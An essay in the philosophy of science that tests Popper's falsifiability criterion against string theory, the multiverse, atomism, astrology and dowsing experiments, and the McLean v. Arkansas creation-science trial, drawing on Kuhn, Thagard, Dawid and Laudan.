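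Nobody can carry out the decisive tests of string theory, but this is hardly a defect in what the theory claims. Polchinski remarks that if the Planck length had been 10⁻¹⁷ cm, physicists would be looking forward to experiments on quantum gravity instead of "whining about falsifiability". In a follow-up, *Why trust a theory?* (2016), he complains that critics blame string theory for the small size of the Planck length, as though some other idea would make it larger. Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, calls this sort of problem "unfalsifiability through inaccessibility". Her example is the claim that life exists in the ocean beneath the surface of Jupiter's moon Europa, which we cannot refute because we cannot search the whole ocean.

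Still, Popper valued falsifiability because we learn when theories fail their tests. We can't learn this way from a theory that only a galaxy-sized machine could refute, even if it meets his criterion by being falsifiable in principle.

Critics who complain that string theorists changed their theory usually start with the extra dimensions. As Norton tells it, string theorists found early on that their theory needed six more dimensions than anyone observes. Critics call that a refutation, but string theorists kept the extra dimensions and said they were curled up. The idea predates string theory, since physicists in the 1920s had tried to unify gravity with electromagnetism by adding a curled-up dimension. Under Popper's rule, the change is judged by whether it made the theory more testable.

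An extra dimension of a definite size can be tested for, because gravity should depart from Newton's inverse-square law at distances shorter than that size. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (Anchordoqui and Lüst, 2026) reports that laboratory tests have confirmed the law down to about 30 or 40 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). One current proposal, the "dark dimension", has a size of roughly ten micrometres, so somewhat better experiments could refute it. But string theory in general does not require any particular size. If tests find no departure from Newton's law, its defenders can propose a smaller dimension, much as believers in proton decay can propose a longer lifetime, and there are about thirty powers of ten between 30 micrometres and the Planck length.

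Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival theory called loop quantum gravity, gives a longer list of failed predictions. In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), he says that string theorists predicted departures from the inverse-square law of gravity below a millimetre, black holes at the LHC and a negative cosmological constant (the energy density of empty space). They also expected the LHC to find "superpartners", heavier partners of the known particles. He accepts that none of these failures falsifies the theory, because string theorists can adjust it, but says that each should lower our confidence in it, since a success would have raised it.

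The LHC's failure to find superpartners should lower confidence in string theory, but how much depends on what people expected. Suppose someone gives the theory an even chance of being true. If they thought the LHC had a 30 per cent chance of finding superpartners if the theory is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false, the failure lowers their confidence only to 44 per cent. If they had put the first figure at 90 per cent, their confidence should fall to 10 per cent. Rovelli thinks the failure should lower belief in string theory dramatically. He is right about physicists who were sure that superpartners would appear, some of whom now say that the theory never required superpartners light enough for the LHC to find.

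Woit made a similar complaint in a blog post also called *Defend the Integrity of Physics*. He wrote that science depends on people admitting when an idea they cherish has not worked, and that prominent theorists were refusing to do so.

### Dawid's reasons for trust

The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to explain why string theorists trust a theory that no experiment has confirmed. Ellis and Silk accuse him of "moving the goalposts". But in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017), Dawid says that only experiments can be expected to settle whether such a theory is right. He also limits his arguments to theories that should yield testable predictions once physicists understand them well enough. He asks how likely a theory is to be *viable*, meaning that its predictions would agree with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as below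 a certain energy.

Dawid first argues that physicists have looked hard for alternatives to string theory and found none. This failure is more likely if few alternatives exist, and the fewer there are, the better the chance that string theory is right. He concedes that physicists may not have been clever enough to find the alternatives.

Suppose we begin with a 20 per cent probability that there are no alternatives. If physicists had an even chance of finding any that exist, their failure to find one raises the probability to 33 per cent. If they had only one chance in ten, it rises to about 22 per cent, a negligible increase. Menon makes the general objection that Dawid has to show that the support is more than negligible. Rovelli adds that alternatives do exist, and that supporters of loop quantum gravity also call their theory the "only game in town", given their own assumptions. Daniele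 Oriti's *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) notes that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of those available. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), Dawid replies that his view is a reason to pursue rival programmes, which makes sense because failing to find alternatives is evidence only if people have seriously looked for them.

The second argument is that string theory has explained things it was not designed to explain. Physicists first used strings to describe particles such as protons, and only later realised that the theory included gravity. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to count the internal states of certain black holes, and their answer matched a formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found by other means. The match is impressive, but it is between two theoretical calculations, since nobody has measured the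 quantity they describe. Dawid himself cautions that the problems string theory seems to solve may be connected at some deeper level that has nothing to do with strings.

Dawid also appeals to the record of particle physics, where theories that met similar conditions have tended to succeed. Almost all particle physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, for example, before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012. But the record depends on which theories we count. Ellis and Silk mention minimal SU(5), a beautiful theory that turned out to be wrong. Many physicists also expected the LHC to find superpartners, which it has not, because of naturalness, the principle that a theory should not need finely adjusted constants. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) accepts that this principle has a real record of success, but denies that the record supports continued trust in the way Dawid's argument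 requires.

Dawid thinks the three arguments support one another, and he does not claim that any of them is strong alone. For example, if physicists in the same field have usually been right when they could find no alternative to a theory, then their failure to find one now is less likely to be due to a lack of cleverness. This is a good reply if the earlier cases resemble string theory. But physicists could check their ideas about the Higgs mechanism against a steady supply of experimental results, while string theorists have had to work largely without such results.

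### Universes beyond the horizon

Many cosmologists think that the early universe went through a period of very rapid expansion, called inflation, and that in some places it may never have stopped. If so, different regions could settle into different solutions of string theory, each with its own particles and forces, and together form a multiverse. We can never see the other regions, because their light cannot reach us. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) argues that the multiverse is a prediction of theories that can in principle be falsified, rather than a theory itself. But if nobody can test a prediction separately, its support has to come from the theory that predicts it, and there is little evidence for string theory.

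Carroll argues that we should judge the multiverse by how well it explains what we do observe. His main example is the cosmological constant, which is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than a simple estimate from quantum theory. If it were large and positive, galaxies could not form, and if it were large and negative, the universe would quickly collapse. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg reasoned that if the constant varies across a multiverse, observers can exist only in regions where it is small, but they should not expect it to be exactly zero. Most theorists at the time expected some unknown mechanism to make it zero. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which suggests a small positive value. Carroll concludes that physicists were right to become more confident in the multiverse, though they had not seen any other part of it.

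Ellis and Silk object that the multiverse could explain whatever astronomers observed. This goes too far against Weinberg's prediction of the cosmological constant, since he would not have expected a value of zero, or one a million times smaller than the largest that lets galaxies form. But his prediction rests on an assumption about how common each value is across the multiverse. Nobody knows how to calculate this for an infinite multiverse or can check it by observation. Carroll admits that a century from now the evidence may still leave the probability of a multiverse somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

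Carroll also describes a version of the multiverse that astronomers can partly test. If other universes form often enough, some should have collided with ours and left circular marks in the microwave radiation from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to set an upper limit on how often such universes form. Carroll thinks it would be strange for an idea to be scientific at one rate of formation and unscientific at a slightly lower one. This is a problem for the sharp line that Ellis and Silk want, but not for Popper's account, in which testability comes in degrees.

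### Atoms before anyone could count them

Atomism, Popper's example of useful metaphysics, began with the ancient Greeks and was still controversial in the nineteenth century. *Atom's Empirical Eve* (Achinstein 2007) compares the views of three scientists. James Clerk Maxwell defended atoms, Wilhelm Ostwald rejected them until experiments by J. J. Thomson and Jean Perrin changed his mind, and Pierre Duhem never accepted them. Norton says that atomism was unfalsifiable for most of its history because atoms were supposed to be too small to detect. He thinks this was a reasonable concern, but that classing atoms with the spirits of Victorian séances would have been "ham-fisted".

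Norton's description suits the Greeks better than it suits Maxwell. Maxwell treated a gas as a collection of moving molecules and worked out that its viscosity should not depend on its density. This surprised him, but he confirmed it by experiment. The same approach gave wrong values for the heat capacities of some gases, which he considered a serious difficulty. Physicists were therefore testing theories about molecules decades before Perrin could count them. String theory has had no comparable success or failure, so in this respect it is closer to Greek atomism, although it is far more precise.

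Popper could class string theory, like early atomism, as a metaphysical research programme and still hold that falsifiability is necessary for science. But physicists who spend years making an idea testable would then not be doing science until they succeeded. Polchinski observes that people judge "theories in the making" differently from finished ones. A more plausible requirement is that a theory must face tests before anyone counts it as established, though scientists may work on it in the meantime. Dawid and Rovelli could both accept this.

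The remaining dispute is partly about resources. Ellis and Silk suggest that journals could move speculative work into other categories, such as mathematical cosmology, and that some physics departments should reconsider how much of it they do. They cite Woit and the physicist Lee Smolin, who argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that string theorists held so many of the posts and grants that other approaches to quantum gravity had little chance. Smolin's criticism would matter even if string theory were fully testable. The eventual success of atomism is not a rebuttal to it, because other elegant ideas failed, including Ellis and Silk's example, Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices.

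### Dark energy and the swampland

Some string theorists now think that measurements of dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, can test their ideas. In what they call the swampland programme, they look for properties that no solution of string theory can have. David Andriot's *Dark energy from string theory* (2026) explains that they typically propose such a limit as a conjecture before anyone can derive it. One conjecture, from 2018, concerns a field φ whose energy density V(φ) would be the dark energy. Except near a peak of V, where a different condition can apply, it requires

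|V′|/V ≥ c,

where V′ is the rate at which V changes with φ, and c is a number of around 1 in suitable units. Standard cosmology assumes that dark energy is constant. Then V′ is zero, which the conjecture forbids.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has mapped millions of galaxies to trace how the universe expanded. Anchordoqui and Lüst report that its results, combined with other data, suggest that dark energy has weakened by about 10 per cent over the last several billion years. When DESI's data are combined with only the microwave background, they differ from what constant dark energy predicts by 3.1 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, a discrepancy that large would occur about one time in 500, but particle physicists usually ask for five standard deviations before announcing a discovery. Adding one set of supernovae raised the figure to 4.2, but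 it fell to about 3.3 after astronomers recalibrated the supernova data. Some other analyses find little or no preference for changing dark energy.

The measured slope is also awkward for a related conjecture, which requires a slope of at least 1.41 when the field has moved extremely far and an average of at least about 0.82 elsewhere. One fit to the data gave 0.70, with an uncertainty of nearly 0.2, which misses the strict limit but is consistent with the weaker one. Anchordoqui and Lüst also describe a formula for V that has roughly the right slope now and reaches 1.41 later. The formula is legitimate, but it shows how much freedom theorists have to fit the data. Anchordoqui and Lüst overstate the evidence when they write that observations are "validating predictions" of the swampland conjectures, though they also call for caution until more data arrive.

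Even a firm result on dark energy would not settle whether string theory is true. Physicists proposed changing dark energy in the 1980s without relying on string theory, so finding that dark energy changes would give the theory only modest support. If dark energy proves to be constant, string theorists can give up the conjecture, which nobody has derived from the theory. In 2003 some of them described solutions with a positive cosmological constant, which became an important part of the case for the landscape. Anchordoqui and Lüst say no attempt to construct such a solution has fully succeeded. If someone proved that string theory has no such solutions, evidence for constant dark energy would count directly against the theory, and astronomers could collect that evidence with telescopes they already have.

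## Astrology and dowsing, which were tested and failed

Astrology is easy to test, unlike string theory, whose tests need machines that nobody can build. Anyone who can collect birth times can check whether people's characters match what astrologers predict from them. Dowsing is even easier to test. Dowsers claim to find underground water with a forked stick, so an experimenter can hide some water and ask them where it is. Researchers have run many such tests, and both astrologers and dowsers have done badly. Few people would call either practice a science, so being falsifiable does not seem to be enough to make something scientific.

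Popper would have disputed this description of astrology, which was his usual example of a pseudoscience.

### Vague forecasts and failed ones

Popper thought astrologers worded their forecasts so vaguely that they could explain away anything that would have refuted a more precise version. "In order to escape falsification they destroyed the testability of the theory," he wrote.

Some astrologers do work in this way. They start from a natal chart, a diagram of where the sun, moon and planets stood at someone's birth, as seen from the birthplace. In a review called *Astrology*, the physicist Shawn Carlson describes a trick that the researcher Geoffrey Dean played on a large group of them (Carlson 1988). Dean showed them the chart of the mass murderer Charles Manson but said it was the singer Petula Clark's, and they found her personality in it. Carlson also mentions three published readings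 of John Lennon's chart, all written after his murder. In each reading, the astrologer found the exact time of Lennon's death in the chart, though each reading used a different time of birth.

In a paper printed in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn agreed with Popper that astrology was not a science but rejected his reason. During the centuries when educated people respected astrology, astrologers made many predictions that plainly failed, and even the most convinced of them admitted it. They explained that forecasting one person's life was extremely complicated, that the tables of planetary positions contained errors, and that few people knew exactly when they were born. Kuhn saw nothing unscientific in these explanations, since doctors and weather forecasters say similar things when they are wrong. He thought the explanations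 began to look like evasions only after astrology had become implausible.

Kuhn thought astrologers lacked puzzles, by which he meant problems that an accepted theory defines and that a skilled person should be able to solve with its help. Scientists spend most of their time on puzzles, and when a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues blame the scientist and keep the theory. An astronomer whose prediction failed could re-examine old observations, make new ones, or adjust the circles Ptolemy had used to model each planet's path. Astronomers worked on such problems for more than a thousand years. An astrologer could explain a failed forecast but could not use it to improve his methods, because too many things might have gone wrong, most of them outside his knowledge or control. Kuhn compared astrology to medicine before the middle of the nineteenth century, a craft whose practitioners followed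 rules that seemed to have worked in the past but had no research to do.

A disagreement among modern astrologers fits this account. The signs of the zodiac roughly matched the constellations they are named after when Ptolemy wrote in about 140 AD. Because the earth's axis slowly wobbles, the two have since shifted apart by about 26 degrees, most of a 30-degree sign. Some astrologers now measure the signs from the stars and others from the sun's position at the spring equinox. Neighbouring signs often have nearly opposite meanings, so, as Carlson points out, the two schools will generally contradict each other about the same client. Astronomers would look for an observation to settle such a disagreement, but astrologers have kept both systems.

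Popper replied that astrologers do solve puzzles, by which he meant minor problems that leave the routine undisturbed, so Kuhn would have to call astrology a science. He also complained, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Kuhn had replaced a rational criterion with a sociological one. The point about puzzles misses Kuhn's meaning. Working out a chart correctly is a minor problem, but solving it teaches an astrologer nothing about why forecasts fail. The complaint about sociology is fairer, because Kuhn's criterion concerns what a community does, not whether the stars affect anybody. Kuhn accepted this, saying that astrology could not have become a science even if the stars had controlled human destiny. That is probably too strong. If they had, astrologers would have had a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, because a large enough survey of birth times could have shown which zodiac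 worked better.

### Thagard's comparison with rivals

In his 1978 paper "Why Astrology Is a Pseudoscience", the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed that a theory or discipline that claims to be scientific is pseudoscientific if it meets two conditions. First, it has progressed less than its alternatives over a long period and faces many unsolved problems. Second, its practitioners make little attempt to solve those problems, show no concern for comparing their theory with others, and are selective about the evidence they consider.

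Astrology meets the condition about progress because psychologists have developed other ways of explaining personality, while astrologers still rely largely on Ptolemy's scheme. A doctrine can therefore become a pseudoscience even if its content stays the same. Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes around 1600, when there was no developed psychology to use instead, so his astrology was not pseudoscience under Thagard's definition. Popper's purely logical criterion does not allow a doctrine's status to change in this way, because a statement has the same potential falsifiers in every century.

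The condition about practitioners is harder to apply because Thagard did not say how many of them must be uncritical. He later gave up the definition. *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria* reports that ten years afterwards he offered a list of features that pseudosciences usually have, including a theory that is neither simple nor unified.

### Carlson's double-blind test

*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson 1983) describes a study that Carlson published in Nature in December 1985. The study tested the claim that a natal chart shows a person's general character. Astrologers had often complained that scientists tested a caricature of their work, so Carlson asked three respected astrologers to advise him on the design. They recommended about ninety colleagues, 28 of whom agreed to take part.

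Volunteers filled in the California Personality Inventory, which uses 480 true-or-false items to score 18 traits. The advisers had picked it as the personality test closest to what astrologers can see in a chart. Nearly all the volunteers whose charts Carlson sent out had documented birth times. Each astrologer received a natal chart and three sets of scores, one of which belonged to the person with that chart, and had to pick the best and second-best fit. Neither the astrologers nor Carlson knew the answers. Someone who guessed would be right a third of the time. The advisers predicted that their colleagues would be right at least half the time.

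The astrologers returned 116 charts and made 40 correct first choices. Guessing would give about 39, and the advisers' prediction was at least 58. If the astrologers had been able to choose correctly half the time, they would have had less than one chance in a thousand of doing so badly. They also rated how well each set of scores fitted, from 1 to 10, and Carlson found that first choices with high ratings were no more accurate.

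In another part of the study, the astrologers wrote descriptions of the volunteers from their charts, and each volunteer tried to pick his own from three. Of 83 volunteers, 28 succeeded, which is what guessing would produce. Carlson drew no conclusion from this because it was not clear that the volunteers could recognise their own questionnaire scores either. People may not know themselves well enough, or may not understand a graph of 18 traits. Later evidence suggests the task is possible with a different questionnaire. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students chose between a real and a false summary of their own personality. They recognised summaries based on a standard personality test more often than expected by chance, but not summaries based on their natal charts.

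In *Appraisal of Shawn Carlson's Renowned Astrology Tests* (Ertel 2009), the psychologist Suitbert Ertel objected to Carlson's analysis. Carlson had planned to check whether astrologers ranked the correct profile first or second more often than expected, but he looked only at how often they ranked it third. Ertel added the first and second choices together and got 86 out of 116, against 77 expected by chance. Results at least that good would occur by chance about 5.4 per cent of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. He then combined all the ratings and found that the correct profiles tended to be rated higher, a result with a 3.7 per cent probability of occurring by chance. He also thought that choosing between two profiles would have been a fairer task than choosing among three. Teresa Hamilton, an astrologer who had advised Carlson, complained that the three profiles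 were often very alike and that Carlson had followed none of her suggestions.

Ertel concluded that Carlson's verdict was untenable, though he did not think the results were good enough to verify astrology. Some astrologers were less cautious, as the title *Support for astrology from Carlson experiment* suggests.

The figures are odd if they come from skill. Someone who could read a chart should rank the right profile first more often than second, but the astrologers ranked it first 40 times and second 46 times. The share of right profiles also peaked below the top ratings. In the numbers that Ertel took from Carlson's graphs, it was 24 per cent for profiles rated 1 to 4, 39 per cent for those rated 5 to 8, and 26 per cent for those rated 9 or 10. Ertel counted the ratings as a replication, but they came from the same astrologers looking at the same charts.

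His point about small effects is stronger. Astrologers who could pick the right profile 40 per cent of the time would still have had roughly one chance in eight of getting 40 or fewer right out of 116. Carlson's study therefore refutes the advisers' prediction but does not rule out a much weaker astrological effect, just as the early proton detectors ruled out short proton lifetimes but not long ones. Still, the astrologers had named a figure in advance, so nobody had to guess what their claim implied, and Ertel's reanalysis does not bring the first choices any closer to that figure.

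### Twelve people and sixty charts

The website Clearer Thinking ran a newer test after its earlier study found no connection between people's sun signs and facts about their lives. *We're launching a scientific test of astrology and anyone can participate* reports that most astrologers responded pleasantly to the earlier result, but some called that study unfair because professionals use the whole natal chart. Greenberg and Ferretti (2024) accepted this criticism in *Can astrologers truly gain insights about people from entire astrological charts?* and designed the new test with the help of six astrologers.

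Astrologers read descriptions of twelve real people, based on questions that astrologers had said they would ask. For each person they chose among five charts, one real and four made from random dates in the same year. The first to match at least eleven people correctly would win $1,000. The main analysis covers 152 participants who had some experience of astrology and expected to beat chance. Guessing would give an average of 2.4 correct answers, and the astrologers averaged 2.49. Nobody got more than five. The five who called themselves world-class experts thought afterwards that they had got about ten right, but they averaged 2.2. Pairs of these experts chose the same chart 28 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

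One result was more favourable. After seeing the data, Greenberg and Ferretti looked separately at the 17 participants they could confirm as professionals. Their average score was 3.29, which would happen by luck only about three times in a thousand if their answers were independent, but they may not have been. Carlson had found a similar weakness in an experiment by the psychologist Vernon Clark, in which thirty astrologers all judged the same ten pairs of charts and averaged almost six right instead of the five expected by chance. If astrologers share an idea of what a certain kind of chart looks like, and it happens to fit one of the cases, that single coincidence can raise all their scores. The 17 professionals all judged the same twelve people, and on three of the questions nearly half of them gave the same correct answer. Greenberg and Ferretti sensibly recommend a new study with only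 professionals and many more people to identify.

### Dowsers in a barn

By the twentieth century physicists knew enough about electricity, magnetism and gravity to rule out any ordinary way for a stick to respond to hidden water. Norton mentions that the physicist William Barrett suggested in 1911 that dowsers were clairvoyant. This desperate-looking excuse protected dowsing only from the objection that it had no mechanism, because a clairvoyant dowser should still be able to find water.

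In 1986 the German research ministry agreed to pay for a large test of dowsing. The physicists Hans-Dieter Betz and Herbert König ran it near Munich, choosing the 43 most promising-seeming dowsers from about 500. They put a water pipe on the ground floor of a barn and moved it between trials to random positions along a ten-metre line. A dowser on the floor above walked along the line and marked where he thought the pipe was. They ran 843 trials over two years.

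Betz and his colleagues found no ability they could detect in most of the 43 dowsers, but they thought about six had some and that chance could hardly explain the best results. They concluded that there was a real phenomenon at the core of dowsing.

Jim Enright, a physiologist at the University of California, San Diego, reanalysed the data in the 1990s and came to the opposite conclusion. He considered the experiments the most convincing disproof of dowsing imaginable. He objected that the organisers had used an unusual method of analysis which they had not fixed beforehand. He compared the dowsers with someone who always guesses the middle of the line, who would miss by 2.5 metres on average if the pipe were equally likely to be anywhere along it. The best of the six dowsers did better than the middle guess by about four millimetres, and the other five did worse. The six also failed to repeat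 their successes from one series of trials to another. With 43 people, about two should pass a one-in-twenty test by luck, and more will pass if the analyst can choose how to score them.

The organisers and Enright agreed on where the pipe had been and where the dowsers had pointed, but not on which pattern of hits would have counted as success. The organisers could have avoided this dispute by defining success before the first trial.

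### Scientific but false

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* concludes that many pseudoscientific ideas are "eminently falsifiable" and have turned out to be false. Larry Laudan had already objected to Popper's criterion on the same grounds, citing a list of cranks. The astrologers' claim excluded a score near one in three, and the dowsers' claim excluded marks scattered at random along the line, so both claims are scientific if falsifiability is sufficient.

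One Popperian reply is to accept that the astrologers' prediction was scientific even though it failed, just as Bohr's model of the atom is scientific even though it is false. This follows from Popper's "if and only if" statement of 1982. It also lets us count the prediction that astrologers would choose correctly half the time as scientific without counting a reading of Lennon's chart that would have suited any date of death.

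Anyone who gives this reply must stop using astrology as a typical pseudoscience. That is a considerable loss for Popper, since Kuhn counted eight entries under that description in the index to one of Popper's books. The reply also puts astrology in the same class as flat-earth theory. Norton discusses two nineteenth-century writers, Samuel Rowbotham and Alex Gleason, who taught that the earth is a flat disc with the North Pole at its centre. On such a disc, the lines of longitude keep spreading apart south of the equator. At the latitude of Cape Town, they should be about 240 kilometres apart per degree, compared with 92 on a globe. Sailors could check this, so the theory is falsifiable, and it is false. Norton objects that calling it falsified science puts it on a level with Newton's physics, which agreed with the available evidence when Newton proposed it, whereas the flat earth contradicted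 centuries of measurement from the start.

A Popperian can answer that Newton's theory is better corroborated than Rowbotham's flat earth theory, because it passed many severe tests before it failed one, while the flat earth theory passed none. This is correct, but it distinguishes the theories by their record in tests, and falsifiability only makes such a record possible.

### Refusing to give up

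Popper's other answer, which he gave about Marxism in 1974, is that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept falsification. On this view, astrologers were entitled to make their predictions but wrong to carry on as before when the predictions failed.

This describes a real fault in much astrology, but it classifies people rather than their theories. The French researcher Michel Gauquelin reported that children tend to be born when the planets are in the same positions as at their parents' births, with odds of less than one in 100,000 that this was luck. According to Carlson, he later discovered a bias in his calculations, repeated the study with 50,000 people and reported that the effect had gone. The psychologist Hans Eysenck published a link between sun signs and personality in 1978 and withdrew it after other researchers showed that it came from people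 who knew what their signs were supposed to mean. Both men accepted falsification, while an astrologer who still believes in either effect does not, but each hypothesis has the same potential falsifiers whoever believes it.

Kuhn noted that Ptolemy, Tycho Brahe and Kepler practised both astronomy and astrology, so a rule about a person's general attitude to evidence would give the two subjects the same status. The rule has to apply to how someone treats a particular claim. It also has to set a limit on how long someone can keep a theory after bad results, since Le Verrier and Einstein did this too. And it has to allow for justified objections to a test, such as the astrologers' complaints about the sun-sign study, which led to a better study, and Ertel's questions about Carlson's statistics.

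Some philosophers are willing to judge people. A. A. Derksen argued in 1993 that the pseudoscientist should be the main target because only a person can have scientific pretensions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He may be right about the word "pseudoscience", but Popper's criterion of 1982 depends only on the logical structure of a sentence, and nobody can tell from that whether the people who believe the sentence are stubborn.

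### Only a minimum

The remaining reply is that Popper never meant falsifiability to be enough to make a theory scientific. Some of his wording, including in the 1953 lecture, does make it only a necessary condition. On that reading, astrology and dowsing can be falsifiable and still fail some other test for science. The objection therefore doesn't refute the reply, which defends falsifiability only as a necessary condition.

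Treating falsifiability as only a minimum requirement for science concedes the point at issue, because the criterion then cannot explain why astrology is not a science. Something else has to explain that, such as Kuhn's puzzle-solving or Thagard's comparison with rival theories, and Popper can no longer claim to have drawn a line between science and everything else. A minimum requirement is also useful only for what it excludes, and this one has trouble with statements about probability and existence that scientists use all the time.

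Kuhn considered a stricter requirement that he thought was close to what Popper wanted. A field would count as a science only if its conclusions followed logically from premises that its members share. This would exclude astrology, because only the most general and least testable forecasts followed from what astrologers agreed on. Kuhn rejected the requirement because it would admit surveying and navigation as sciences and exclude taxonomy, historical geology and the theory of evolution.

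## Creation science in the American courts

By 1981 American lawyers as well as philosophers were arguing about Popper's criterion. In March of that year Arkansas passed Act 590, which required public schools that taught evolution to give "balanced treatment" to creation science. In 1968 the Supreme Court had struck down an Arkansas law against teaching evolution because the First Amendment forbids the government to establish a religion. Ruse (2021) explains in *The Arkansas Creationism Trial Forty Years On* that creationists could no longer keep evolution out of schools. They asked instead for equal time for a rival account that they presented as science.

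The Act defined creation science as the scientific evidence for six claims:

- The universe, energy and life appeared suddenly from nothing.
- Mutation and natural selection cannot explain how all living kinds developed from a single organism.
- Plants and animals change only within the fixed limits of the kinds first created.
- Humans and apes have separate ancestors.
- Catastrophes, including a worldwide flood, explain the earth's geology.
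- The earth and living things began relatively recently.

William McLean, a Methodist minister, led a group of plaintiffs who sued the state. Creationists had been reading Thomas Kuhn and argued that evolution and creation science were rival "paradigms", Kuhn's word for the frameworks in which scientists work. If choosing a paradigm takes a kind of faith, they reasoned, schools have no good reason to prefer one to the other. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted a philosopher who could use Popper to answer this argument, and called Michael Ruse.

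Ruse told the court that a theory is scientific only if one can at least imagine evidence against it. His imagined evidence against evolution was very old rocks full of mammals and primates, then nothing for billions of years, then mammals again. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked whether creation science was testable, he replied, "Not really genuinely testable," according to the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project's transcript, *Testimony of Dr. Michael Ruse*. His example was English moths, which had become darker as soot blackened the trees they rested on. Creationists said this did not count against them because they accepted evolution within kinds. Since nobody had defined a "kind", they could say the same about almost any change that biologists observed.

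On cross-examination, the state's lawyer pointed out that the creationist Duane Gish had used Popper too, to argue that neither evolution nor creation science was a scientific theory. Ruse answered that he did not accept everything Popper said. Looking back, he writes that he was never a Popperian and that he considers falsifiability one of the marks of genuine science.

### Judge Overton's five features

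Judge William Overton struck down the Act on 5 January 1982. In his opinion, which appears in the TalkOrigins Archive's *McLean v. Arkansas Board of Education*, he drew on Ruse's testimony to list five essential characteristics of science:

1. Natural law guides it.
2. It explains things by reference to natural law.
3. It is testable against the empirical world.
4. Its conclusions are tentative.
5. It is falsifiable.

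Overton found that creation from nothing is not science because it depends on a supernatural act that no natural law guides or explains and nobody can test. He dismissed the flood on similar grounds because creationist writers themselves said it required a miracle. He also found that "relatively recent" had no scientific meaning and that creationists had taken their figures of 6,000 to 20,000 years from the genealogies in the Old Testament.

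Overton also considered how creationists worked. Applicants to the Creation Research Society had to affirm that Genesis is historically and scientifically true. He wrote that people may conduct an inquiry however they like, but that their method is not scientific if they settle on the answer beforehand and let no evidence alter it.

The list of features was only part of the legal argument. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), a law was unconstitutional if it had no secular purpose, if its main effect was to advance or inhibit religion, or if it entangled the government too closely with religion. Overton found the Act failed all three parts. He needed the list for the part about effects, because if creation science had been science, teaching it would have had an effect besides promoting religion. Education Week (1982) reported that the state's attorney general decided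 not to appeal because he did not think he could win.

One piece of testimony is hard to reconcile with the list. Chandra Wickramasinghe, a witness for the state who believed that comets had brought life to earth, testified that "no rational scientist" would explain the earth's geology by a worldwide flood or believe that the earth was less than a million years old. Overton quoted this with approval, but if the evidence is so plainly against these claims, they must be testable.

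### Larry Laudan's attack

The philosopher Larry Laudan made this objection in "Science at the Bar" (1982). He thought that Overton had reached the right verdict "for all the wrong reasons". Geologists have tested the creationists' claims by measuring the age of rocks and looking for traces of a worldwide flood, and the claims are false. Laudan thought that calling them untestable gave up the strongest argument against them and excused creationists from answering the evidence.

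Laudan also objected to other items on the list. Creationists had revised some of their views, and scientists also hold some principles very firmly. Scientists often establish that something happens long before they find a law that explains it. Laudan thought the question for schools was whether the evidence favoured evolution or creationism.

Ruse replied that the plaintiffs had to show that creation science was religion, because the Constitution forbids schools to teach religion but not bad science. He also argued that one cannot tell from a claim's wording alone whether it is falsifiable. Someone who says that the earth is flat, but would change his mind on seeing a ship's masts appear over the horizon before its hull, has made a falsifiable claim. If he has religious reasons for dismissing all such evidence as an optical illusion, his position is unfalsifiable. Ruse said that the creationists'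 position on the flood was unfalsifiable in the same way.

His legal point is correct as far as it goes, but the plaintiffs did not need a definition of science. Graham Oppy's *Creationism on Trial* notes that Overton's findings about purpose and entanglement did not depend on the five features, and either was enough to strike down the Act. Even the finding about effects required only that creation science be *bad* science, because teaching bad science would not have advanced science either. Oppy suggests that Overton meant to call it bad science. That reading would explain why Overton dismissed the separate ancestry of humans and apes as a "bald assertion" even though the claim is easy to test, but it does not fit his statement that creation from nothing is neither testable nor falsifiable.

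Ruse's point about the flat earth, like Popper's remark about Marx's followers, shifts attention from the claim to the person who makes it. A flat earth protected by unlimited optical illusions may well be a new theory with no potential falsifiers. But the Act listed claims, and a teacher could in principle have presented the evidence about the age of the earth without refusing to give up Genesis.

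This proved very difficult. Marianne Wilson, who ran the science curriculum in the state's largest school district, had to write a guide to creation science. She found every creationist text unusable because of its religious content. She resorted to a *Reader's Digest* article about atomic clocks to suggest a young earth, and she found nothing substantial on the flood. Her experience supports Overton's verdict better than the claim that creation science cannot be tested does.

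### The argument against any criterion

In *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, Laudan (1983) extended his criticism to every attempt to separate science from everything else. He held that a criterion must fit the cases most people agree on, be precise enough to apply, and show that scientific claims have better support than others.

1. A criterion must give both necessary and sufficient conditions. With only necessary conditions, we can say that something is not science but never that anything is. With only sufficient conditions, we can say that physics is science but never that astrology isn't.
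2. Popper's criterion lets in every crank who is prepared to name an observation that would change his mind, including believers in the Loch Ness monster and builders of perpetual motion machines.
3. Degrees of testability do not help. Popper's method can compare two theories only if one implies the other, and no theory in physics implies astrology.
4. No other feature belongs to all the sciences and to nothing else. Some scientific theories are well tested and some are not, and the same is true of claims outside science.
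5. There is therefore probably nothing for a criterion to find, and we should drop words like "pseudoscience" and ask which claims have good evidence behind them.

It is reasonable to expect a complete theory of science to give both necessary and sufficient conditions, but the Arkansas case required less. Overton had to decide whether creation science was science, and he could have ruled against it by finding one necessary condition that it failed. Falsifiability was a poor choice because creation science's claims about the flood and the age of the earth are falsifiable.

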